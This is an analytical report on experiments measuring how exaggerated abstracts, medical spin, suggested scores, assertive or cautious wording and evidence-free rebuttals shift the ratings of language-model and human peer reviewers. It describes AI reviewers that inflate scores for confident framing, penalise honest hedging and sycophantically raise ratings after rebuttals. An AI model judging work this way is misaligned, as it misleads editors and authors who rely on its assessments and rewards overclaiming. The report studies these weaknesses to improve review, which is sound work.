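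There are other explanations for the higher scores. Longer abstracts have more room for a novelty phrase, and *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), a study of nearly the same articles, found that abstract length and complexity were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's scores than with departmental grades in many fields. Some departments may also train their staff to write abstracts in a certain way. Abstracts that claimed novelty in two or more ways scored higher for originality than those that claimed it in one, but this does not show that the wording was responsible, because a study that uses a new method to make a new discovery should score higher than one that does only one of these. Kousha and Thelwall accordingly make no causal claim. To show that the phrases raise scores, an experiment would have to score the same paper with and without them.

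### The same paper with an exaggerated abstract

Li, Hu and colleagues tested this in a very small experiment. They had a model write sentences that exaggerated one paper's contribution without giving any data, and added them to the abstract and conclusion. Their review system then scored each version on a 100-point scale five times. The original received 85, 85, 87, 87 and 85, averaging 85.8. The exaggerated version received 85, 92, 92, 85 and 88, averaging 88.4.

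The 2.6-point increase is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Two of the five scores for the exaggerated version were no higher than the lowest score for the original. Even if the effect is real, the experiment can't show how much of it came from the abstract rather than the conclusion, or whether other papers would gain as much.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberate worst case in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*. They reworded only the abstract, about 3.5% of each paper's text, and AI reviewers that had the whole paper rated more than a third of the papers higher, by roughly a point out of ten. Experiments that reword a whole paper test a broader effect, since they also change the descriptions of methods and results.

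### Spin in medical abstracts

Medical researchers have tested how overstated abstracts affect people, and computer scientists have since run the same test on models. Reporting a trial so that a treatment seems more beneficial than the results show is called spin. An abstract with spin might leave out a disappointing main result and emphasize a subgroup of patients who did better. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of abstracts contained spin in a sample of trials whose main result was not statistically significant. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin and found only two that measured its effect on readers.

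*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) reports the SPIIN trial. The researchers took abstracts with overstated conclusions, all from cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main outcome, and rewrote each one without spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all with experience of running trials or reviewing grants, to read one abstract in either its original or rewritten form. Those who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment's benefit 0.71 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

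The clinicians rated the trials with spin 0.59 points less rigorous, but were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article. Their ratings of the study's importance and of whether another trial would be worthwhile did not differ significantly. So although spin made the treatment look better, it made the research look less rigorous, and a reviewer's job is to judge the research.

Yun and colleagues asked 22 language models the clinicians' five questions about the same 30 pairs of abstracts. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and several trained specially for medicine. On average, they rated the benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract had spin, nearly five times the clinicians' difference, and all 22 showed a larger difference than the clinicians. Spin had less effect on their ratings of rigour and importance.

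When asked whether each abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But the six models that were right more than 80% of the time still generally shifted their ratings more than the clinicians did. They could evidently detect spin but didn't apply that ability when asked only for a rating.

When Yun and colleagues asked the models to decide whether the abstract had spin before rating the treatment, the difference in rated benefit fell from 3.38 to 1.14. They also told the models to treat an abstract with spin more sceptically. A model could therefore have reduced the difference by taking points off whenever it decided an abstract had spin, without looking at the results any more closely.

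Spin also affected ratings made from summaries. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite the abstracts in plain language, then had three of the models rate the treatments from these summaries alone. Depending on the model doing the rating, summaries of abstracts with spin still got benefit ratings 2.5 to 4.3 points higher than summaries of abstracts without it. An AI reviewer that summarises a paper and then judges it from the summary could pass on exaggeration in the same way.

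### How much of the difference is a mistake?

The two versions of an abstract in this test sometimes contained different facts, so their ratings should not always match. For one cancer trial, the rewritten abstract dropped a favourable-looking secondary result and added figures on deaths and treatment failure that showed no benefit. For another trial, on screening for cervical disease, the abstract with spin gave a favourable result for a subgroup of women, and the rewritten one gave the non-significant result for everyone. GPT-4o mini rated the benefit 7 with spin and 3 without, and some of that drop is a reasonable response to different evidence. But the clinicians read the same pairs, so the different facts don't explain why the models' ratings moved so much further than the clinicians' did.

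*Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* reports a trial with a cleaner design, which randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care doctors to read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. The abstracts were otherwise identical and stated the main result clearly. The doctors' ratings of the treatment's benefit differed by only 0.07 points out of 10 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.42), and those who read the overstated version rated the conclusion almost one point less valid. An overstated conclusion does little harm to readers who can see the contradicting result and check it. Yun and colleagues did not test their models this way, although this design is the closest to reviewing a full paper.

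Many of these doctors missed the problem. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, analysed the 567 who completed the trial. Of the 286 who read an overstated conclusion, 159 (56%) rated its validity below 5 out of 10. The odds of doing so were about three times as high for doctors who had led clinical research. But those doctors were also more likely to give low marks to conclusions that were *not* overstated, so some of their apparent resistance to overstatement was general severity. The same could be true of a harsh AI reviewer, and a test can only show this if it includes abstracts that are not overstated.

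Spin changed the ratings of readers without training more than those of clinicians. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues asked 900 members of an online patient community to read news stories about drug studies, again with or without spin. Those who read the stories with spin rated the treatment's chance of benefiting patients 1.7 to 2.3 points higher. The researchers had added warnings about the studies' limits to the versions without spin, so part of this difference was also a sensible response to new information.

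Yun and colleagues also tested the models on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. The models' average difference was smaller, at 1.99 points, perhaps because GPT-4o removed the spin less thoroughly than the human experts had. The results for all these readers are below.

| Readers | What they read | Rise in rated benefit with spin (0 to 10) |
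|---|---|---|
| Japanese primary care doctors | Abstracts, main result clear in both versions | 0.07 |
| Clinicians with research experience | Cancer abstracts | 0.71 |
| 22 models, asked to look for spin first | The same cancer abstracts | 1.14 |
| Patients and caregivers | News stories | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 22 models | Abstracts from other medical fields | 1.99 |
| 22 models | The same cancer abstracts as the clinicians | 3.38 |

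Only the rows for the cancer abstracts compare people and models on the same texts. The models were clearly worse than experts there, and no test has compared patients with models directly. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may differ for current ones. The finding more likely to hold is that a model that can recognize spin can still be swayed by it unless someone asks it to check.

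### Handing the reviewer a score

Anchoring means letting an early piece of information, such as an abstract, somebody else's score or the reviewer's own first rating, weigh too heavily on the final judgment. With an abstract, persuasion is hard to separate from evidence because the abstract contains real information about the research. A suggested score contains no scientific information, so it avoids this problem.

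*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) tested how suggested scores affect language models' reviews of 98 papers in the health professions. Two to four specialists had already reviewed each paper for a university's internal assessment, and the researchers rounded the average of their scores to a whole number from 1 to 4. Three open-weight models, two small ones and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, then reviewed the papers with and without a suggested score. When there was a suggestion, the prompt said that a specialised system had already screened the paper and given it that score, and instructed the model to depart from it only on substantial evidence. The experiment therefore measured how far the models followed an instruction to anchor on the suggested score.

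In the main setting, one of the small models reviewed each paper with every possible suggestion from 1 to 4. Its final score matched the suggestion in 31.9% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.32. Preiss and Yang take this as a sign that the model did not simply copy the number. The effect is even weaker than it sounds, because a model that ignored the suggestions and always gave a paper the same score would still match one of the four, or 25%. In the other settings, up to 48% of scores matched the suggestion.

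The researchers also tried suggesting the specialists' own score. All the models then agreed with the specialists more often, but the increase varied widely. In the main setting, the small model's agreement rose from 49% to 55%, and the large model's from 64% to 84%.

Of the small model's 150 reviews that had disagreed with the specialists, 69 moved to the right score. But of the 144 that had already agreed, 51 moved away from the right score even though the suggestion confirmed it. For the large model, 76 of 106 wrong scores became right and only 16 of 188 right ones became wrong. The large model was following the suggestion, while much of the small model's movement was chance.

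Preiss and Yang then checked whether the reasons in the reviews changed along with the scores. They used another model to sort each sentence into praise, criticism and other kinds of comment. When a score had been too low and the suggestion raised it to the specialists' level, the share of sentences about strengths typically rose by 5.6 percentage points and the share about weaknesses fell by 3.3. When the score stayed too low, these changes were only 2.1 and 0.4 points. Reviews whose scores came down to the right level had less praise for novelty, while those whose scores stayed too high had slightly more.

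The tone of the reviews followed the score, and since the models had to write their reasons before giving each number, the tone changed first. This doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the change, because a model that happens to write a warmer review the second time will probably give a higher score even without a suggestion. Most of this analysis also used the noisy small model. Comparing reviews of the same paper after a suggestion of 1 and after a suggestion of 4 would be a much better test. Preiss and Yang had generated those reviews, but they analysed the text only for suggestions that matched the specialists' scores.

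Their last comparison is the most useful because it concerns the content of the criticism, not just its tone. They had a model list the points in the specialists' reports and check how many the AI reviews covered, giving half credit for partial matches. Where the AI score had been too low, the reviews covered more than three-quarters of the strengths the specialists had mentioned. Where it had been too high, they covered only 24% of the specialists' criticisms when the suggestion had corrected the score, barely more than the 20% they covered when it had not.

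In the main setting, 46% of the scores that had been too low moved to the right number, as did 46% of those that had been too high. When a score came down, though, the review rarely mentioned the faults that the specialists had found. These figures rest on automatic labels that no expert has checked, and the papers were mostly strong ones from a single field. Still, an author or editor reading one of the corrected reviews would see the right score and a more guarded tone, but would have little idea what was wrong with the paper.

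## Does assertive or cautious wording across a paper change the verdict?

An AI reviewer that reads a whole paper is exposed to its tone in every section, including the methods and results, which don't change when only the abstract is reworded. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* is the largest test of how this affects scores. The researchers took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, 20 from each of six bands of human rating, and removed everything that identified the authors. Two AI agents, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then rewrote each paper from its source files. Each agent made twelve versions of a paper by shifting one of six features of the wording in one of two opposite directions, always starting from the original. For novelty, for example, one version stated the paper's claims more assertively and the other more cautiously.

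Five AI reviewers read every version: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each reviewed every version once under an ordinary conference instruction and once under a stricter one, without being told that an agent had rewritten the paper. They returned 42,396 usable reviews, including reviews of some further versions that changed all six features together. They rated papers on ICLR's 2025 scale, and the researchers compared each version's rating with the same reviewer's rating of the original under the same instruction.

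The agents were told to stay within what each paper's evidence supported. They could reword the whole narrative, including captions and the discussion of results, but were not allowed to invent experiments, change reported values or present limited evidence as certain. The experiment therefore measures the effect of framing and doesn't show how reviewers treat false claims. However, this limit depended mostly on the agents following their instructions. An automatic check confirmed that citations, equations, code and figure files had survived the rewrite, but it could not detect slight overclaiming.

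### Which features of the wording mattered

The table shows the average change in the overall rating across all five reviewers, both agents and both instructions.

| Feature | Version | Change | Opposite version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty and claims | More assertive | +0.187 | More cautious | −0.353 |
| Evidence | More emphasis on comparisons | +0.289 | Less emphasis | −0.303 |
| Scope | Broader | +0.136 | Narrower | −0.289 |
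| Contributions | Signposted | +0.192 | Blended into the text | +0.049 |
| Technical language | More formal | +0.142 | Plainer | +0.034 |
| Vocabulary and sentences | More complex | +0.017 | Simpler | +0.006 |

The large differences in score came from how strongly a paper presented its claims, evidence and reach. Assertive and cautious versions of the same paper scored 0.54 points apart, more than the 0.37 points that the average ICLR rating gained over the 2025 rebuttal period. Ornate prose did not raise scores, so the reviewers were not simply rewarding papers that sounded academic.

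These effects are unlikely to be due to chance. Under the ordinary instruction, the 95% confidence interval was a loss of 0.26 to 0.42 for the cautious versions and a gain of 0.06 to 0.21 for the assertive ones. For novelty, evidence and scope alike, the stronger version outscored the weaker one in more than 100 of the 120 papers. The share of ratings at 6 or above, the favourable side of the acceptance line, differed by 12 percentage points between the assertive and cautious versions, 13 between the two evidence versions and 9 between the two scope versions.

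For novelty and scope, the losses from cautious wording were about twice as large as the gains from assertive wording. An author who already writes as firmly as the evidence allows therefore has little to gain from more assertive wording and more to lose by toning the paper down.

The novelty versions differed more from each other in their contribution and soundness scores than in their presentation scores, and so did the evidence versions. Narrowing the scope mainly lowered the contribution score. A rewrite that preserves a paper's content should usually leave its contribution and soundness scores unchanged. Some of these changes could have been legitimate if they had appeared mainly in the presentation score.

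The result for evidence is the hardest of the three to interpret. In the versions that gave comparisons more emphasis, the agents also made it clearer which methods, baselines and datasets the paper was comparing. A reviewer that had overlooked a comparison in the original might reasonably raise its soundness score after finding it. This can't explain the result for novelty, where the agents changed how confident the paper's wording was and had no instruction to make the evidence easier to find.

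### How the five reviewers differed

The averages hide large differences between the reviewers. The next table shows the changes under the ordinary instruction for the versions that GPT-5.5 wrote.

| Reviewer | Average for originals | Assertive | Cautious | More evidence emphasis | Less evidence emphasis | Broader scope | Narrower scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | +0.12 | −0.25 | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.06 | −0.30 |
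| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | +0.23 | −0.33 | +0.36 | −0.10 | +0.38 | −0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | +0.29 | −0.38 | +0.18 | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.12 | −0.11 | +0.11 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | −0.15 | −0.47 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.18 | −0.45 |

GPT-5.5's scores hardly changed, and it gave the cautious versions the same average as the originals. Sonnet 5 scored every version in the table lower on average than the originals, including the assertive ones, and did the same for all twelve versions that GPT-5.5 wrote. It marked the cautious versions down more than the assertive ones, so like the other reviewers it preferred assertive wording to cautious wording, but it preferred the originals to both.

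Sonnet 5 may have penalized the assertive versions for claiming more than the evidence supported. That would be good reviewing, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the cautious versions claimed less than the originals and their scores fell more than those of the assertive versions.

Opus 4.8's rewrites generally produced a wider score gap between opposite versions than GPT-5.5's did. OpenAI's two reviewers raised their scores more for Opus's strengthened versions than for GPT-5.5's, so models' occasional preference for text from their own family doesn't explain the difference.

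### Telling the reviewer to be strict

The stricter instruction told reviewers to demand concrete evidence before giving a high rating and not to reward polish or confident framing. It lowered the average rating of the rewritten papers by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93. The ratings also came closer to those of the human reviewers, who had given the original papers an average of 4.78. Under the ordinary instruction, all five models had been more generous than the humans, by between 0.4 and 2.9 points. (The comparison is rough, because ICLR's human reviewers used a slightly different scale in 2026.)

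The reviewers were harsher under the strict instruction, but the researchers conclude that it did not consistently change sensitivity to wording, since some reviewers responded more strongly under it and others less. On average, sensitivity tended to increase. The gap between the two evidence versions grew from 0.46 points under the ordinary instruction to 0.72 under the strict one. The gap for novelty grew from 0.47 to 0.61, and the gap for scope barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.43.

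Part of the widening is probably a ceiling effect. Under the ordinary instruction, Gemini gave 104 of the 120 original papers an 8, and it almost never scores higher, so the rewrites had little room to improve the score. When Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers to emphasize the evidence more, Gemini's average rose by only 0.23. The strict instruction lowered Gemini's average for the originals to 6.46, and the same rewrites then raised it by 0.93, the largest gain any reviewer gave for changing a single feature. A lenient reviewer can therefore look robust in this kind of test because its scores are already close to the highest it usually gives.

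The strict instruction also changed which papers gained from rewriting. Papers ranked much the same under both instructions (correlation 0.86), but a paper's gain or loss under one instruction barely predicted its gain or loss under the other (0.08). Different reviewers agreed just as little about which papers gained. An author could expect assertive wording to help on average with most of these models, but could not predict whether it would help a particular paper.

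### Changing everything at once

The researchers also had both agents shift all six features in the favourable direction at once. The effect depended almost entirely on which agent did the rewriting. Opus 4.8's versions raised the average rating from every reviewer, by 0.29 points overall under the ordinary instruction and 0.46 under the strict one. GPT-5.5's versions gained 0.02 and 0.05, less than the average gain from its single-feature changes. Under the strict instruction, Opus 4.8's rewrites raised the share of papers rated 6 or above from 31.5% to 42.9%, although they added no new results.

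Further rewriting brought little additional gain. With Opus 4.8, a second rewrite of the same paper helped somewhat, but a third added almost nothing. Showing the agent a review of its first attempt didn't help, because second passes without the review did slightly better on average than those with it.

Other researchers have confirmed that rewriting alone can raise scores. Baumann and colleagues found that a single automated rewrite raised the scores of 60 ICLR 2026 papers by an average of 0.45 points, even though the rewrites added both hedging and emphatic words. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, found that AI reviewers were easier to impress with a paper's strengths than to persuade to drop their criticisms.

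### Why low scores rose and high scores fell

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* reports that when Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 pushed all six features together, papers that a reviewer had first rated 3 or lower gained 1.42 points on average. Papers first rated 5 gained 0.51, those rated 6 gained 0.19, and those rated 8 or higher lost 0.88. These differences alone are not enough to conclude that weak papers have the most to gain from a confident rewrite.

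Most of this is probably regression to the mean. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a 5 in half of its runs and a 6 in the other half. If the first review gives a 5, a second review of the unchanged paper will average 5.5, which looks like a gain of half a point. If the first review gives a 6, the second will look like a loss of the same size. When papers are sorted by their first score, the bottom group includes more papers that were scored unluckily low and the top group more that were scored luckily high, so a second review will tend to move both groups towards the middle. The ends of the scale add to this, since a paper rated 3 has little room to fall.

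Regression to the mean pulls scores in the same direction whatever the wording, so it should raise the scores of both the assertive and cautious versions of low-scored papers. The study's figures show this. For papers that GPT-5 mini had first scored 5, the average rose by 1.00 for GPT-5.5's assertive versions and by 0.09 for its cautious ones. For papers first scored 8, the average fell by 0.77 for the assertive versions and by 1.81 for the cautious ones. Chance would produce the shared rise or fall, while the gap of about one point between the two versions, at both ends, is the effect of the wording.

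The other check sorts the papers by their human ratings, which random variation in the AI reviewer's scores can't affect. The pattern then nearly disappears. Papers with the lowest human ratings gained 0.28 points from the combined rewrite, and the next two groups gained 0.23 and 0.10. The top group gained 0.20, but it held fewer than five papers.

Some real difference could still exist, because the AI and human ratings of the originals correlated at only 0.40 to 0.62. The researchers acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain part of the pattern, but they don't estimate how much. A simple, direct test would be to review each original twice, sort the papers by the first score and measure the change from the second score.

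None of this undermines the averages in the first table. The researchers chose the papers by their human ratings, not their AI scores, so lucky and unlucky first reviews should roughly cancel out across the set.

### A test in which boldness lost points

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, ran a smaller experiment on cautious and bold wording. They took 100 ICLR 2025 papers, 25 from each of the conference's four outcomes (oral, spotlight, poster and reject), and had a program rephrase the key claims to make a cautious, a neutral and a bold version of each paper. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 then rated the versions and the originals from 0 to 10. The table shows the average change in rating from the original, with 95% confidence intervals.

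| Version | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 (−0.62 to −0.41) | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.17) |
| Neutral | −0.03 (−0.11 to +0.05) | −0.07 (−0.15 to +0.01) |
| Bold | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) | −0.24 (−0.38 to −0.10) |

Wang and colleagues call this a "penalty for caution" and say the bold versions scored nearly the same as the originals. That description fits Gemini 2.5 much better than GPT 5.1. Gemini 2.5 took five times as much off the cautious versions as off the bold ones. GPT 5.1 took almost the same amount off both, so it seems to have penalized any departure from a plain tone.

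The neutral versions, which stated the same claims plainly, scored about as well as the originals. This suggests that rephrasing alone did little to lower scores, and that the loss begins only when the wording becomes tentative.

Cautious wording lowered scores in both experiments, by an average of 0.39 points in Wang and colleagues' test and 0.35 in the larger one, although the papers, reviewers and rewriting methods differed. The larger study also cites work outside peer review in which models that grade answers gave lower marks to answers expressing uncertainty, even when those answers were no less correct. The penalty varied by reviewer, and GPT-5.5 barely applied one in the larger study, but no reviewer in either experiment substantially rewarded cautious claims.

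The two studies got opposite results for bold wording, which raised scores by 0.19 points in the larger study and lowered them by an average of 0.17 in the smaller one. The choice of reviewers alone could explain the difference. Sonnet 5 marked assertive papers down while GPT-5 mini marked them up, so a study that used only Sonnet 5 would also have found that boldness doesn't raise scores.

The rewriting instructions are another likely cause. The agents in the larger study could strengthen a claim only where the evidence supported it, but Wang and colleagues describe no such limit on their bold versions. If some of those versions overclaimed, a small loss is the correct response. The larger study's agents also reworded the whole paper, while Wang and colleagues' program changed only the key claims, and a few bold sentences may seem out of place in an otherwise measured paper.

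The quality of the papers is a less likely cause. Three-quarters of the papers Wang and colleagues used had been accepted, so they may have had less room for improvement. But in the larger study, papers with high human ratings responded to wording about as much as papers with low ones. The best test would be to give both sets of bold versions to the same reviewers.

### What this does to authors who state their uncertainty

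The reviewers may have been applying a rule that usually works, which is to treat tentative wording as a sign of weak evidence. Careful authors hedge when they know their evidence is weak, and they know their data better than any reader does, so a reviewer that can't inspect the experiments might reasonably rely on their wording. In these experiments, however, the hedges carried no information about the evidence, because a program had added them without changing the papers' results.

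The rule is still a bad one for a reviewer to follow. If two groups have the same shaky result, the one that admits its doubts gets the lower score. Other authors can see this, or learn it from feedback tools, and stop hedging. Hedges would then become rarer and less informative to reviewers. Authors only have to delete their qualifications to benefit, and no check of a paper's numbers would catch that. Neither experiment suggests that they need to make false claims.

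Both experiments tested caution applied across a paper's claims, whether or not the evidence called for it. Good authors hedge selectively, stating well-supported results firmly and doubtful ones tentatively, and a reviewer might treat that kind of caution better. The AI reviewers that Zhang and colleagues used counted frank reports of negative results as a strength. A specific admission ("the effect disappeared on the smallest dataset") gives the reviewer a fact to weigh, which a softer verb does not. To test whether AI reviewers penalize calibrated caution, a study would have to weaken the wording only where the evidence is weak and compare those papers with versions that state every result with equal confidence.

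Human reviewers may penalise caution as well. Neither team tested its rewritten papers on human reviewers, so the experiments can't show whether authors who hedge would do better with a human panel. A human panel would at least spread the risk, because its members react differently to tone. A conference that relied on a single AI reviewer would apply that model's reaction to every paper, and a paper's chances would change whenever the conference switched models.

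## How do AI and human reviewers change their scores after a rebuttal?

Authors get a second chance to influence a verdict when they reply to the reviews. Experiments on AI reviewers have mostly tested whether they give in too easily, while studies of human reviewers have mostly examined whether they are too stubborn.

### A confident reply with no evidence

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of a rebuttal that offers no new evidence. They used the same 100 ICLR 2025 papers and the same two models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1, as in their experiment on cautious and bold wording. Each model reviewed a paper and rated it from 0 to 10. A program then wrote a reply that confidently contradicted the model's criticisms, and the model rated the paper again.

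Gemini 2.5's average rating rose by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48) and GPT 5.1's by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71). Neither model lowered any score. Papers that ICLR had rejected gained about as much as those it had chosen for oral presentation. GPT 5.1 therefore rewarded confidence in a reply, although it had marked down boldly worded papers.

Wang and colleagues report in their text that the scores rose for 81% of papers, but the caption of the matching figure gives 89% of cases across both models. Both could be right if the 81% counts only papers whose scores both models raised, but Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

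On either figure, the rises were frequent and small. The average rise across all the scores was 0.53 points, so the scores that rose went up by about 0.6. Whole-number ratings could not have produced this, because each rise would have been at least one point. On ICLR's own scale that year, the smallest step was one point and most steps were two. A human reviewer whose opinion improved by 0.6 points would have had to leave the score unchanged or raise it by more than that.

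As reported, the study had no control in which the model reconsidered its scores without seeing a rebuttal. Chance alone can't explain the result, since it would have lowered some scores too. But a model that raises its scores whenever someone asks it to reconsider would produce the same pattern, whatever the authors wrote. If the model instead becomes stricter on a second look, as Opus 4.6 did in Guo's test, the rebuttal's true effect would be larger than the measured one.

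The study also didn't test a rebuttal with real evidence, so it can't show whether either model would have raised its score further if the rebuttal had supplied a missing experiment.

### Rebuttals written by a model

Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic replies in *ReviewerToo*. They built a reviewing system on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and ran it on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, of which 893 had been accepted and 1,070 rejected or withdrawn. The system's reviewers included a "theorist" focused mainly on formal rigour, an "empiricist" focused on experiments and a "pedagogical" reviewer focused on clarity.

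In some runs, another agent wrote a rebuttal on the authors' behalf and the reviewer then responded. The agent answered the most serious criticisms and could propose revisions, such as releasing code or adding an experiment. It had to support its replies by citing the reviews or earlier literature, but it had no new results to report because it worked only from the manuscript, the reviews and a literature summary.

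After the rebuttal, all three reviewers agreed less with ICLR's decisions. Sahu and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that were right with the share of papers ICLR accepted that the reviewer also accepted. They averaged the F1 scores for acceptances and rejections. The average fell from 69.9 to 63.8 for the theorist, from 70.5 to 61.9 for the pedagogical reviewer and from 64.8 to 59.7 for the empiricist.

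The table that breaks down these results has two mislabelled columns, headed FPR (false positive rate) and FNR (false negative rate). If those headings were correct, the empiricist would have wrongly accepted 43.8% of the papers ICLR rejected and wrongly rejected 86.3% of those ICLR accepted, before any rebuttal. That would be far worse than guessing, and it would imply an F1 score of about 33 instead of the printed 64.8.

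The table's numbers fit if the columns give the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepted and the share of rejected papers that it rejected. On this reading, the empiricist's F1 score is 64.3 before the rebuttal and 60.2 after it, close to the printed 64.8 and 59.7. Ten of the table's fifteen rows match to within one point, and four more to within about three. The last row is off by five points, but the paper's main results table gives a different F1 score for the same setup, and that score matches the calculation. Swapping the meanings of the two columns would give similar F1 scores but contradict the paper's accuracy figures and its statement that false positives rose after the rebuttal.

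With the columns read correctly, the empiricist's results convert into numbers of papers:

| Empiricist's decisions | Before the rebuttal | After the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that it accepted | 391 of 893 (43.8%) | 676 of 893 (75.7%) |
| Rejected papers that it rejected | 923 of 1,070 (86.3%) | 511 of 1,070 (47.8%) |
| Share of all papers that it accepted | 27% | 63% |
| Share of decisions matching ICLR's | 67% | 60% |

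Compared with ICLR, which accepted 45% of this sample, the empiricist was too strict before the rebuttals and too lenient after them. It ended up accepting 285 more of the papers ICLR had accepted, but also 412 more of those ICLR had rejected. Net of changes in the other direction, it reversed 57% of its initial rejections of papers ICLR accepted and 45% of its initial rejections of papers ICLR rejected. The rebuttals therefore worked only slightly better for the papers ICLR accepted.

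A reviewer can do worse because it accepts papers too readily or because it has become less able to tell good papers from bad. Before the rebuttal, the empiricist accepted 43.8% of the good papers and 13.7% of the bad ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. Afterwards it accepted 75.7% and 52.2%, a gap of 23.5 points. Both acceptance rates rose by more than 30 points, while the gap shrank by less than seven.

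Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, puts the two changes on one scale. Suppose the reviewer forms an impression of each paper and accepts every paper above some cut-off, and that the impressions of good and bad papers form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. On the empiricist's figures, the rebuttal lowered the cut-off by 1.0 standard deviations and reduced the distance between the curves by 0.3, from 0.94 to 0.64. The rebuttal therefore mainly made the empiricist more lenient, but it also made it worse at telling good papers from bad ones. Shown one of each, it would have preferred the good paper about three times in four before the rebuttal and about two times in three after it.

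The other two reviewers also became more lenient. The pedagogical reviewer's acceptance rate rose from 26% of all papers to 63%, and the theorist's rose from 49% to 68%. The theorist's rate had already been close to ICLR's, so the increase moved it further away.

Sahu and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, because the models treat the rebuttals as coming from real people. That is plausible, but this experiment also didn't have the models review the papers again without a rebuttal. Some rebuttals may also have contained good arguments, and accepting those isn't sycophancy. ICLR's decisions are an imperfect benchmark, because ICLR made them after the real authors had replied and revised their papers. The study also reports lower ratings for the written reviews after rebuttals, but for each reviewer these ratings are almost exactly proportional to the F1 scores, so they aren't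 separate evidence.

Leniency does less harm when a conference accepts a fixed number of papers. In the simulated conference of *AgentReview* (2024), where language models played the reviewers, authors and area chairs, removing the rebuttal and the discussion after it barely changed the final decisions. *AgentReview* suggests that the reviewers may have anchored on their first impressions, or that every paper may have improved during the rebuttal, leaving their order much the same. If every score rises by half a point, the ranking doesn't change, but any paper judged against a fixed threshold has a better chance of acceptance. The drop in the empiricist's ability to tell papers apart is more serious, because moving the threshold can't fix it.

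### A randomized trial of human reviewers

Authors often complain that human reviewers ignore good rebuttals. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested one possible reason, that reviewers anchor on their first score. They randomly split 108 computer science researchers, all doctoral students or people with doctorates, into two equal groups. Each participant reviewed the same invented paper during a video call. The paper described a tool for flagging untrustworthy products in online shops.

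An animated figure showed the main result, that the tool raised an outcome from 2.21 to 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 5. The control group saw the animation from the start. The other group saw only its first frame, where the outcome had risen to 2.23. After this group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to notice a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. The animation then worked, and they could revise their scores.

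This setup avoided several problems of a real rebuttal. The correction clearly improved the paper, and it was the same for all participants, whatever they had criticised. The fault seemed to be technical, so they had no reason to hold it against the authors. They also believed that the study was about new kinds of media in papers, so they didn't know that the researchers were testing them for stubbornness.

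Participants who first saw the frozen figure gave the paper an average overall score of 5.52 out of 10, compared with 6.04 in the control group. After seeing the working figure, they raised their average to 5.91, and the remaining difference of 0.13 was not statistically significant. Their scores for the paper's evaluation, the category that the figure affected most, rose from 1.91 to 2.39 out of 4, slightly above the control group's 2.35. Liu and colleagues reported no evidence of anchoring.

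The trial was too small to rule it out. Scores varied more than the researchers had expected, and the standard error of that 0.13-point difference works out at about 0.29. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall of about 0.7 points, but the frozen figure had lowered scores by only 0.52 in the first place. The 13 participants who were least confident in their reviews ended up half a point below their counterparts in the control group, while the confident ones matched theirs exactly, but with so few people this is only a hint.

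Only 15 of the 54 participants (28%) changed their overall score after seeing the working figure. Nine raised it by one point and six by two, while the other 39 kept the same score even though the main result had become much stronger. But people who had seen the strong result from the beginning scored the paper only about half a point higher, so a typical reviewer had little reason to change their score. The share of reviewers who change their scores is therefore weak evidence of stubbornness unless we know how many should have changed them.

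### What happens at real conferences

Most human reviewers keep their scores after a rebuttal. Kargaran and colleagues found that at ICLR 2025, 75% of reviewers kept their rating, 23% raised it and about 1% lowered it. In 2024 the figures were 81%, 17% and 1%. The ratings that rose in 2025 did so by an average of 1.7 points, from 4.64 to 6.34. Liu and colleagues report that 9.8% of reviews changed score at NeurIPS in 2016 and 13% at ACL, a language-technology conference, in 2018.

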